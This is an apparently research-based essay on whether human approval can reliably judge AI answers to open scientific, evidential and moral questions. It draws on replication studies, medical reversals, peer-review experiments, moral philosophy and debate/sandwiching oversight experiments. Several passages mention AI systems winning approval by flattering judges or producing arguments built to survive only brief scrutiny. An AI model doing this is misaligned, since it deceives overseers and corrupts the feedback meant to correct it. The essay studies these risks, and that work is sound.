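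The aether theories of the 18th and 19th centuries were successful by this standard, although there is no aether. Laudan also cites chemists' old theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers often conclude from such cases that, since so many successful theories were false, today's may well be false too.

Laudan also gives examples of the opposite error. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of the 18th century worked so badly that most chemists abandoned it. Wegener's theory of continental drift was unsuccessful for about thirty years. A judge who approves theories because they succeed will sometimes approve false ones and reject ones that are largely right.

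Laudan's counterexamples show that a successful theory can be false, but not that most successful theories are, because he chose theories that had failed. He acknowledges that a proper test would need "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he does not attempt.

The best reply to the pessimists is that scientists rarely abandon a whole theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. For example, scientists kept Fresnel's formula for light in moving water after they abandoned the aether. If the surviving parts were the ones that produced the successful predictions, scientists had good reason to trust those parts.

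This makes the historical record look much better, but it is less useful to someone judging a theory today, who has to pick out the reliable parts before knowing which will survive. Maxwell was sure of the material aether, the part of his theory that later physicists dropped.

### Published findings that others repeated

A replication tests a published claim again with independent evidence. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, reported its attempts to replicate 100 psychology papers. According to The New York Times (2026), the group matched the original results 39% of the time, and a similar project in cancer biology confirmed fewer than half of 50 experiments.

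A newer project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), covers the social sciences more widely. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the plan for each replication in advance. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the original.

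Counting each paper once, 49% of the replications found a statistically significant result that matched the original, 40% found no significant effect, and 10% found a significant effect that contradicted the original. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce a significant result in the opposite direction only about 2.5% of the time, so some of the original claims may have been the opposite of the truth, at least for the people in the new studies.

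The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Reviewers and editors had approved all of these papers, so a failed replication is evidence that they approved a false claim. But a replication can also miss a real effect by chance or because it studied different people. The replications were likely to detect effects as large as those first reported, but many real effects are probably smaller. If the replications detected only 60% of real effects, and 2.5% of false claims replicated by chance, a success rate of 49% would mean that about 81% of the claims were true.

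The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. They add that a successful replication doesn't prove a claim, because both studies may use the same faulty measure. Repeating a study removes random errors much more reliably than errors that both teams share.

The sample has limits too. Tyner and colleagues selected papers at random but could replicate only those for which they found a willing team and enough resources. They left out qualitative research and claims that an effect does not exist.

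### Treatments that doctors already used

Randomised trials provide something closer to ground truth about medical treatments. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched for medical reversals, cases where a trial finds that a practice doctors already use is no better than an older or lesser alternative.

One study found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and the American Medical Association's journal, *JAMA*, mostly from 2003 to 2017. Of these, 1,644 tested established practices rather than new ones, and the study counted 396 of them (24%) as reversals. A systematic review (a study that collects the trials on a question) confirmed the result for 209 of the 396. For the rest, the review was inconclusive or there wasn't one. If only the confirmed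 reversals are counted, the rate is 13%.

One example is bevacizumab, a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2008 for breast cancer that had spread. It cost $88,000 per patient per year. Later evidence showed that the drug did not improve overall survival, and the regulators withdrew approval for this use in 2011.

An earlier count, in *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), was higher. Ten years of articles in one leading journal included 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 40% reversed the practice, 38% reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

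These are rates of false approval among the practices that researchers tested, and the rate for medicine as a whole could be much lower. Researchers have more reason to test a practice if they doubt it, and journals may prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, and researchers test 100 of them and find that 24 are no better than the alternative. That means at least 2.4% of all the practices are no better, but the true figure depends mostly on the 900 that nobody tested.

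Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that doctors adopt many practices because the biology seems plausible or because non-randomized studies look promising. People judging an AI's answer to a question about evidence often have no better grounds for approving it. The reversals show that such grounds have misled doctors hundreds of times, even on questions that a trial could settle.

### Papers that leading journals rejected

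The share of approved claims that turn out to be true is a poor measure of how well reviewers judge. Suppose researchers submit 100 claims, 10 of them true, and reviewers approve 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. They approve nine of each, so half of the approved claims are true. If 50 of the 100 claims were true, reviewers with no skill could get the same result by tossing a coin. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to check how many of the rejected claims were true.

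*Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) describes a study in which Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and the *Lancet*. The three journals published only 62 of them. Other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 changed radically or disappeared.

Siler, Lee and Bero used later citations as a measure of quality. Papers with better reviews received more citations on average, so the reviewers' opinions carried some information. But the three journals they studied had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

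*Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that this is weaker evidence than it seems. The journals accepted only 6.2% of all the manuscripts. If each of the top 14 had the same 6.2% chance as any other paper, the probability that the journals would reject all of them is

$$(1 - 0.062)^{14} \approx 0.41.$$

The rejections therefore suggest that the journals weren't very good at recognising outstanding work, but don't show that they were biased against it. If each of the 14 papers had had a 30% chance of acceptance, the probability of rejecting them all would have been below 1%. This calculation is a little unfair to the journals, because Siler, Lee and Bero singled out the top 14 after seeing the data.

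The study measures false rejection only if a highly cited paper should have been published in one of these three journals. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, said an excellent paper might not suit the journal's readers. Citations measure influence, not truth, and researchers also cite papers because they contain a useful method or a mistake.

### Two committees and the same papers

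In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and comparing their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

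| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process with other reviewers. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Some of the disagreement came from borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded decisions that a committee had marked as close, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

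If each paper deserved either acceptance or rejection, one of the two committees was wrong every time they disagreed, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In 2021 that makes at least 203 wrong verdicts out of 1,764, or about 12%. The true number could be much higher, because both committees could have been wrong about any of the 679 papers on which they agreed.

Cortes and Lawrence also studied where the disagreement came from. They split the score $y_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

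$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After correcting for generosity, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27). Averaging more reviewers reduces the personal part but not the shared part, which includes any mistake that all the reviewers make.

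Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but judge badly. When judges make mistakes, some inconsistency can even help, because it gives unfashionable kinds of papers an occasional chance. An AI judge that always applied the same mistaken standard would never give those papers that chance.

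Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05), but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but struggled to identify good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers may be partly because their scores were similar, which makes any correlation harder to find. But human approval is often used in training to make similarly close comparisons, ranking answers that all look good.

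Authors are no more consistent about their own work. In a survey at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

### Answers that nobody submits

Reviewers can only reject work they receive. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for research that scientists might have been holding back. The title alludes to physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

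Researchers identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a computer program that compared the words and keywords of articles to find the narrow fields in which each scientist had worked. They compared the number of papers in these fields, before and after the death, with the number in similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

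After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 21% relative to the comparison fields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the new work came from people outside the field, who drew on different and more recent ideas. The rise among non-collaborators was greatest for the most cited papers, with an increase of about 38% in the top 1% by citations and none in the bottom quarter.

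Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their power over funding or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. There is some evidence that surviving collaborators could restrict entry, since outsiders' publications rose less after a scientist's death where more of those collaborators sat on funding panels.

The study suggests that counts of rejected papers understate how much work a dominant opinion can suppress. It doesn't directly measure false approval or false rejection, because nobody had judged the missing papers and the eminent scientists may have been right. The harm to science is uncertain, since the newcomers did not publish more overall and their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying the results to fields with a different structure,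 such as particle physics.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

These rates come from particular fields, and they can't simply carry over to a judge who reads AI answers to a new question. A more general guide comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

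- The environment must be regular, so that signs the expert can notice are reliably related to what happens next.
- The expert must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but good play reliably improves their chances.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many babies, and test results soon showed which babies were infected.

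Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. This is a problem for the proposal to let raters choose "cannot judge", because raters who lack skill may not realise it.

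Experts may also be inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's verdicts and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a model always produces the same verdict from the same information.

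A reward model also imitates human judges, so it too might outperform them by filtering out their random errors. But it can still copy their systematic errors. Its advantage may also disappear when an AI is trained to get high scores from it, since the clinicians' patients weren't trying to get a particular score.

The two conditions concern intuition, and experts who have time to calculate or run an experiment can do better. The conditions apply best when a judge reads an answer and decides whether it seems right. How well judges meet them depends on the kind of open question.

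Checking a finished proof meets both conditions unusually well. The rules of logic are fixed, and a counterexample shows clearly that a step was wrong, although nobody found one for Kempe's proof for eleven years. Judging whether an unfinished approach will succeed is much harder to learn. A mathematician may see only a few major problems in a specialty solved during a career, and the approach that solved one may not work on the next.

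Outcome questions vary greatly in how soon their answers are known. Weather forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right, while someone who predicts the results of drug trials may wait years for each one. Giving more weight to judges with a good record works only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A good record on drug trials is weak evidence that someone can predict the effects of a new kind of AI.

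Evidence questions usually fail both conditions. A donor choosing between health programmes may wait ten years for results, which will also depend on wars, weather and changes in government. Researchers who work on such questions get faster feedback, but it is mostly the approval of reviewers and colleagues. Years of this feedback can teach them what reviewers like without making them much better at recognising the truth.

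It can also be hard to identify the experts. Researchers in Klein's tradition often ask colleagues who the experts are, and look for evidence that the colleagues' opinions reflect real success. Fire captains, for example, can point to fires that did less damage than expected. Many questions about evidence have no comparable record, so the choice of expert also depends on other people's approval.

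On value questions, no later event shows that a verdict was wrong. Moral philosophers have plenty of practice with such questions, but their feedback is mainly other people's arguments and judgements.

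## Moral and philosophical questions

Whether judges can be wrong about a moral question at all depends on how approval relates to moral rightness.

On one view, approval is evidence of a moral truth that holds whether or not anyone approves of it. If thoughtful people approve of the answer that eating animals is permissible, that is some reason to believe it, but they could all be mistaken. On another view, a moral answer is right because people would approve of it if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them properly.

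Judging answers by informed, reflective approval is different from holding that whatever people actually approve of is right. If actual approval made answers right, the first opponents of slavery would have been wrong until they had persuaded enough people, and an AI could make any moral answer right by persuading its judges to approve of it.

### Ideal observers and reflective equilibrium

Ideal observer theories define a right action as one that an imaginary perfect judge would approve of. Jason Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that, on these theories, the observer's approval makes the action right rather than revealing that it already was. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, has no personal stake or special attachments, judges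 consistently and is otherwise like a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would make the definition circular.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from real people's considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgments a person makes when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. The person then looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both the judgments and the principles until they agree.

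For example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A person who approves of diverting it might adopt the principle of saving as many lives as possible. But that principle implies that it is right to push a man off a footbridge if his body would stop the trolley, which the same person may think is wrong. The person can give up the judgment about pushing or revise the principle so that it forbids using someone's death as a means of saving others. The revised principle has implications for further cases, so the process continues.

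In wide reflective equilibrium, the usual version of the method, a person should ideally consider every plausible principle and every argument for and against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "an impossibly demanding method", which people can only approximate.

Reflective equilibrium is compatible with treating approval either as evidence that an answer is right or as the standard for what is right. Rawls presented an early version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) as a way to discover reasonable principles, so he treated the agreement of good judges as evidence. Someone who treats approval as the standard can hold that a moral answer is right if it would survive complete reflection.

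Neither theory supports using quick verdicts as a target. Rawls counted a judgment only if the judge had inquired carefully into the facts, everyone concerned had a fair chance to state their case, and the judge had nothing to gain or fear from the result. The judge also had to feel certain, and competent judges at other times and places had to agree. If competent judges split evenly between one answer, the opposite answer and not knowing, none of their judgments counted.

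A rater who spends a few minutes comparing two AI answers about euthanasia meets few of these conditions. The rater's verdict is weak evidence of either a moral truth or what an ideal judge would approve, so a developer has to allow for error on either view.

### Who approved of slavery

For most of recorded history, the leading thinkers, lawyers and clergy of slave-owning societies accepted slavery. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. European governments chartered companies to trade in slaves, and between the 16th and 19th centuries traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships for the Americas. In 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good".

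Some people objected to slavery long before abolition. Aristotle mentions opponents who thought it unjust because it rested only on law and force. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a written protest that appealed to the Golden Rule. The Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. Enslaved people objected by escaping, going to court and revolting, and in 1804 the revolt in Haiti ended in independence. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his enslavement in 1789.

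How much consensus there was on slavery depends on who is counted. In 1860, about 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved. A poll of the state's free white men would have shown broad support for slavery, but a majority of all adults would probably have opposed it if they could have answered safely.

Abolitionists publicised conditions on slave ships and plantations and argued from religious principles that many slave-owners already professed. But argument alone did not end slavery. The British Parliament abolished it in most colonies with an 1833 act that paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. The United States abolished it in 1865, after a civil war. Historians still dispute how much moral argument mattered compared with economic interests and revolts.

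Evidence could refute the factual claim that enslaved people were content, but not, by itself, the moral claim that one person may own another.

Someone who treats approval as evidence can conclude that the slave-owners' consensus in favor of slavery was false. Someone who treats reflective approval as the standard can reach the same conclusion, because the slave-owners profited from slavery and mostly failed to imagine being enslaved. Rawls's requirements that judges have nothing to gain and that everyone concerned gets a hearing would have exposed the problem in 1850. A developer can check whether both requirements are met without knowing the right answer. The requirements are less useful when nearly every available judge benefits from a practice, or when those it may harm can't speak for themselves, such as animals and future generations.

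### Whether a similar mistake is happening now

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong catastrophic if it is serious, many members of society share responsibility for it, and it happens on a large scale, meaning roughly a million victims a year or something morally comparable. He assumes that there are moral truths and that a whole society can sincerely get them wrong.

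His first argument is inductive. Nearly every other society has done terrible things that many of its members thought were right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while keeping slaves and crucifying people. People today can likewise see how far their values have improved but not how far they still have to go.

Williams admits that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression. He also relies on present moral views to count past mistakes while arguing that present views are unreliable. This weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because if there are moral truths and two societies disagree about something grave, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

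A critic could reply that modern societies have learned from earlier mistakes. Williams answers that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. This is a good reason to expect further mistakes, though it doesn't show that any of them is as bad as slavery.

The other argument starts from the many moral questions a society could get wrong, such as who matters morally, how harshly to punish, how much to help the poor and what it owes to future people. On many of these questions, it could err in either direction. If abortion is as bad as murder, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year. If it is harmless, a culture that taught women otherwise has pressured many of them to take on burdens they had no duty to accept.

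Suppose someone is 95% confident about each of 15 independent questions that society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that it is making none is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46,$$

so there is a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. The result is sensitive to both assumptions. At 99% confidence in each answer, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 14%. If the confidence stays at 95% but the possible mistakes tend to occur together, the chance could be as low as 5%. If no two of them can occur together, it is 75%. Williams points out that many of the possible mistakes do exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, and that a full list would have far more than 15 items.

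Doubt about whether moral truths exist affects every item at once. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that they exist, and that no catastrophe is possible if they don't, should lower the 54% to about 38%. The argument therefore makes an unnoticed catastrophe a serious possibility, but nobody knows how to measure the numbers that determine whether it is more likely than not.

Williams concludes that societies should try to learn quickly and keep their policies easy to change. He gives the example of a constitutional amendment that the US Congress passed in 1861, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery if the states had ratified it. Training widely used AI systems on what people morally approve of today might also make change harder, if the systems keep repeating current views to people who would otherwise have questioned them.

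### Questions without a consensus

Specialists have no consensus on many philosophical questions. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers.

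| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box or both? | Both 39%, one 31%, other 30% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45%, other 10% |
| Should one push the man off the footbridge? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |
| Are there objective moral truths (moral realism)? | Yes 62%, no 26%, other 12% |
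| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18%, other 7% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do.

Newcomb's problem shows how people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which choice is rational. A predictor that is right 99% of the time offers someone a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place when the person chooses, so taking both always gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Running the experiment would confirm the averages but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

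If one of the three listed theories of right action is correct, at least 63% of the respondents did not endorse it. Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, likewise thinks that an individual philosopher is unlikely to be right about a big question, although he argues that research communities can answer such questions despite disagreement. AI training, however, usually relies on individuals' verdicts.

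Philosophers may take a long time to agree. When Bourget and Chalmers compared survey answers from similar departments in 2009 and 2020, the largest shift in the relative popularity of any answer was 7.5 percentage points. Among people who took both surveys, most shifts were below two points. Bourget and Chalmers consider it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

Ethicists agree more on practical questions than their dispute over theories suggests. The web page *ethics data* presents two surveys of ethicists. In the first, 91% of those who took a side thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. In the second, all 48 participants agreed that slavery was wrong. People with different theories often reached the same practical answers, which is some evidence that they reasoned independently. However, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about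 ten to one, so shared political views may explain part of the agreement.

A developer who trains an AI on approval has to choose whose approval to use, and that choice can determine the AI's answer. According to a survey that Bourget and Chalmers cite, 60% of ethicists but only 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. An AI might learn that eating meat is wrong if trained on the ethicists' approval, and that it isn't if trained on the other philosophers' approval.

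Training can also turn a small difference in support between two views into a uniform answer. Suppose each judge approves only of answers that match their own view. By the PhilPapers figures, 48% of philosophers would approve of an AI that always answers that eating animals is permissible, and 45% would approve of one that always answers the opposite. Training for the highest average approval would favour the first answer every time. An AI that described the disagreement would represent philosophers' views more accurately, but it would win more approval only if the judges rewarded such answers.

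A larger and more diverse group of judges wouldn't necessarily give better answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that parents must physically punish children to raise them properly. In some countries a majority believe this. Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI which faithfully represented every population's values would sometimes have to endorse practices that its developers publicly condemn.

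### Aiming at a better verdict

Several proposals would train or design AI to follow a better verdict than people give now. In 2014 Paul Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, an AI called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal to defend, so it has no reason to resist correction if Hugh would disapprove of its resisting. Hugh may use AI help while he considers an action, as in amplification.

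On a moral question, Arthur, the AI, gives the answer Hugh would approve after careful thought, rather than the one he would approve at first. That answer still depends on Hugh's own judgment, so if he would defend slavery even after a month of thought, Arthur will defend it too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) idealises people much further. He illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B, which he would have asked for had he known. Yudkowsky proposes extending this to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up closer together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

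An AI could aim for answers that people would approve of if they were fully informed. This would help with the question of slavery if its defenders would have changed their minds once they really understood enslaved people's lives. It gives no answer if fully informed people would still disagree, and the split over Newcomb's problem suggests that some disagreements might survive a great deal of reflection.

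Kazeev and Phan also want AI to follow what people aspire to rather than what they reward in the moment. People want accurate and honest AI, but often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would train AI for competence, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would measure each of these against something other than approval, so their solution is not strictly a form of idealised approval. An AI's forecasts can show whether it is accurate, and the results of its advice can show whether it is competent. Where no such measure favours one side, as between economic growth and conservation, they would have the AI present the range of reasonable views.

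They reject coherent extrapolated volition as the basis because it still defines correctness by what people would want. Yudkowsky's AI would tell a kind lie if idealised humanity approved of it, but theirs would not.

Measuring competence by results makes flattery less useful on outcome questions, but it helps much less with value questions, as slavery again shows. In South Carolina in 1850, an AI could have given a slave-owner accurate, honest and effective advice that broke no law. Kazeev and Phan could reply that they mean a stronger form of the rule of law, with impersonal rules and no arbitrary power, and that an AI could refuse lawful but harmful requests. But then somebody has to decide that slavery is an arbitrary power or a harm, and many judges of the time would have denied it. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to present.

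### Estimating a verdict nobody can observe

The main objection to idealised approval is that nobody can observe the idealised verdict. A developer can find out what a person thinks after a day of reflection, but not what that person would think after 500 years of reflection with perfect information. Present judges, or a method they chose, have to estimate the verdict, and the estimate can contain the errors that the idealisation was supposed to remove.

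Kawall discusses a similar objection to ideal observer theories from Linda Zagzebski and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who doubt that people can imagine how an omniscient observer would react. He replies that people need only predict the reaction, not share the observer's point of view, just as someone can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echo. He adds that people don't need certainty and can learn from moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who helped found houses for the homeless during the Great Depression.

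These replies make moral knowledge possible on an ideal observer theory, but they don't give a developer a way to check it. Nobody can correct mistaken predictions about an ideal observer by watching one, as they could with a bat. Choosing exemplars also requires moral judgment, and Calhoun's admirers, for example, would be very unlikely to have chosen an abolitionist.

Developers can observe modest improvements in judgment. Suppose Hugh gives quick verdicts on 100 moral answers, then spends a day on each and changes 20 of them. An AI that reproduces his quick verdicts perfectly will match 80 of his slower verdicts. An AI that also learns to predict 15 of the 20 changes, and predicts no others, will match 95. A developer could measure this gain and then use the AI to predict slower verdicts on new questions.

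The experiment shows only what happens after a day. One suggestion is that an AI could learn from such cases what kinds of mistakes people discover when they think longer, and extend the pattern to mistakes they would never discover. That might work if the hidden mistakes resemble the discovered ones, but the data can't show whether they do. Longer reflection may not even lead to a single verdict. Two people who read the same arguments in a different order might reach different conclusions and keep them. Defining the ideal verdict would then require choosing an order, and nobody has a neutral way to do that.

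### What makes philosophical reasoning good

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that people understand fairly well why proofs and experiments work but have no comparable account of philosophical reasoning. Without one, it is hard to program an AI to reason well about philosophy, or to tell whether training has taught it to. An AI might then speed up science and technology much more than it improves the philosophical judgment people need to use them well.

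Dai compares philosophy to a debate that may never end, because the next argument could always reverse the conclusion. He also compares it to a computer that can keep revising its answer without signaling which revision is its last. A judge who finds an argument convincing after ten rounds can't know whether the eleventh would refute it. This is a particular problem for training on approval, because an AI could learn to produce arguments that hold up only as long as judges usually think about them.

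One reply is that people can reason well, and teach others to, without a theory of good reasoning. Children learn to speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and philosophers made progress before anyone explained how. An AI might learn the same way from examples of good philosophy. But while fluent speakers usually recognize a child's grammatical mistakes, experienced philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so the AI would learn the standards of whoever selected the examples.

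Another reply is to postpone the difficult questions. An approval-directed AI could help with ordinary work, avoid irreversible steps and leave philosophy to people, who could take as long as they liked. This fits Williams's advice to keep policies easy to change, and it makes a complete theory of philosophical reasoning less urgent. However, some decisions can't be postponed, such as how to treat the billions of farm animals raised every year. Continuing as before is also a choice, and it may be seriously wrong.

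Carlsmith's more limited aim also reduces the problem, since it is only to evaluate AI research as well as the best human experts could. A developer would need to do no worse than the people who do philosophy now, rather than recognise perfect philosophy. But where experts are evenly divided, this standard gives the developer no verdict to use as a target.

Some questions that were once philosophical now have precise answers. In 1936 Alan Turing gave an exact account of what it means to follow a mechanical procedure, and mathematicians soon used it in proofs. Researchers could test whether judges, or AI systems that had read only earlier texts, would have recognised Turing's account as better than its rivals. Success would be evidence that philosophical judgment can identify good answers before other methods confirm them. But such tests can include only questions that people eventually learned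 to settle, and moral questions may not be among them.

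## Experiments on people judging answers they cannot check

To study how people judge answers to open questions, researchers can use questions that specialists have already settled and recruit judges who don't know the answers. The questions look open to these judges, but the experimenters know the correct answers and can count every false approval and false rejection.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman and colleagues recommend sandwiching, with experts marking the results only at the end. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the experiment, aiming for a method so reliable that non-experts get the right answer on the first attempt without anyone marking it. Most experiments use an answer key instead of live experts.

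Early results were encouraging but uneven. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read. People who could chat with an AI beat the AI alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters had evidence the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others found little or no benefit when weak AI judges could see the same material as the debaters.

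Most debate experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign the AI the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for its own answer. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes the AI scores 75%, which is much harder for debate to beat.

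### Accepting what the AI says

Catching the AI's mistakes may have contributed little to the success of Bowman and colleagues' participants. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the AI. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear for the story questions.

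That strategy can produce high scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions, and the AI is right on 60% of any group of questions. The person alone would score about 55 by guessing on the other 60. Accepting the AI's answers to those 60 raises the score to 76, compared with 60 for the AI alone. But the person has accepted all 24 of the AI's mistakes on those questions. On an open question, nobody knows the answer, so a person following this strategy can only accept the AI's.

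Recchia and colleagues then tested whether research helps. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

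People with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and people without them got 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 got 75% right. About 16 hours of research per person therefore produced no improvement over accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Some increase is reasonable when a search finds nothing against an answer. Suppose 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident should rise to 81% after finding nothing. But across all the wrong answers, including those the research exposes, average confidence should fall to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they treated their research as stronger evidence than it was.

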